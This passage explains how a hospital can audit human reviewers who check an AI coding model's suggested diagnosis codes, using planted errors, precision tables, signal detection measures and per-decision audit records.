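A hospital can measure how many wrong codes reviewers catch by planting suggestions it knows are wrong, as Dratsch and colleagues did. The best ones to plant are mistakes the model has actually made, taken from notes that two coders have recoded blindly. A random code, such as a broken wrist for the invented patient, would be too easy to spot. The test also needs suggestions known to be correct, to count how often reviewers reject them, and lists with a correct code removed, to see whether reviewers add it.

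Reviewers should know that some wrong codes are planted to test them, but not which ones. Planted codes should be rare enough that reviewers don't become unusually suspicious. The software has to remove any planted code that a reviewer accepts before it reaches the patient's record or the bill.

Suppose that the model makes 1,000 suggestions and 200 are wrong. The test shows that reviewers catch 60% of wrong codes and wrongly reject 5% of right ones:

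| Suggestions | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Wrong | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

Precision rises from 80% to 760/840, or 90.5%, but the review loses 40 correct codes. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how serious each kind of error is. The 60% is also the catch rate, *r*, that the hospital needs to decide which suggestions are worth checking.

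The same figures show what a second reviewer would add. Suppose first that she independently judges every code that the first reviewer rejected, and that her decision is final. Alternatively, she could check 100 accepted codes that the first reviewer marked as doubtful, of which 40 are wrong:

| Procedure | Second reviews | Right codes accepted | Wrong codes accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
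| One reviewer | 0 | 760 | 80 | 90.5% |
| Second reviewer, equally good, checks all rejected codes | 160 | 798 | 128 | 86.2% |
| Second reviewer, who catches 90% and wrongly rejects 2%, checks all rejected codes | 160 | 799 | 92 | 89.7% |
| Second reviewer, equally good, checks 100 doubtful accepted codes | 100 | 757 | 56 | 93.1% |

Checking only the rejected codes can't remove any of the 80 wrong codes that the first reviewer accepted. It can only restore codes, some of them wrong. Checking doubtful accepted codes works better here, but only if the first reviewer can tell which ones are doubtful. The hospital can also use planted errors to test whether the reviewer can do this.

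The test needs many planted errors. If reviewers catch 60 of 100, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 69%. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 70%, for example after adding contrary evidence to the screen, the hospital would need about 350 planted errors with each version. It would need more if a few coders made most of the decisions. Randomly assigning notes to the two versions would show whether the new screen caused the improvement.

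### Why an override rate is not enough

Software can easily count how often reviewers override suggestions, but that number doesn't reveal whether they override the right ones. All three of these reviewers reject 160 of the 1,000 suggestions:

| Reviewer | Wrong codes rejected | Right codes rejected | Override rate | Precision afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no wrong rejections | 160 | 0 | 16% | 95.2% |
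| Catches 60%, wrongly rejects 5% | 120 | 40 | 16% | 90.5% |
| Rejects codes at random | 32 | 128 | 16% | 80.0% |

A falling override rate is just as ambiguous, because the model may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped checking. The number of coders who use a tool is no better a measure. In the Kaohsiung trial, use rose to 91%, which Dai and colleagues interpret as a sign of growing familiarity and trust, but coders who trust a tool may also check it less.

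Berger and colleagues separate the ability to tell right advice from wrong from the general tendency to accept it. They use two measures from signal detection theory, which in their standard form are

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *H* is the share of right advice that a person follows, *F* is the share of wrong advice she follows, and *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. The reviewer who accepts 95% of right codes and 40% of wrong ones has a *d*′ of 1.90 and a *c* of −0.70, and the negative *c* means she leans towards accepting. The reviewer who rejects codes at random accepts 84% of both right and wrong codes, so her *d*′ is 0. Berger and colleagues calculate the rates only for cases where the person first disagreed with the model, so a hospital shouldn't compare its figures directly with theirs.

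### What to record for each decision

An auditor who finds a wrong code a year later needs to know what the reviewer saw when she accepted it. By then, the doctor may have amended the note, and a new version of the model may give a different score and highlight different words. The software should therefore save the details at the time of the decision. For the pneumonia suggestion, the record might look like this:

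| Item | Example | Use in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Note version | Discharge summary, version 2 | Shows whether "ruled out" was already in the note |
| Model version | Version 4.1, threshold 0.5 | Links the error to others by the same model |
| Suggestion and score | 486, pneumonia, 0.71 | Shows whether errors cluster at certain scores |
| Evidence shown | "Pneumonia suspected on admission" (for), "Pneumonia ruled out" (against) | Separates a poor display from a poor decision |
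| First judgement | Pneumonia not on the reviewer's own list | Shows whether the suggestion changed her mind |
| Action | Rejected | Allows a comparison with the final bill |
| Reason | Ruled out by the doctor | Distinguishes a clinical reason from a billing one |
| Time spent | 95 seconds in the note, 6 seconds on the code | Reveals decisions too quick for a real check |

The record also needs the reviewer's identity and role, any second reviewer's decision, and a hidden mark on planted errors. For each code the reviewer added, it needs the model's score, even if it was below the threshold. Without that score, an auditor could not tell whether the model had almost suggested kidney failure, for example, or had missed it completely.

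Review time is an imperfect measure of how carefully a reviewer checked the codes. A reviewer who accepts 15 codes within 20 seconds of opening a 1,400-word note can't have read it in that time, but a short time may be enough if she already knew the note from an earlier query. A long time doesn't prove that she checked carefully, because she may have been on the phone.
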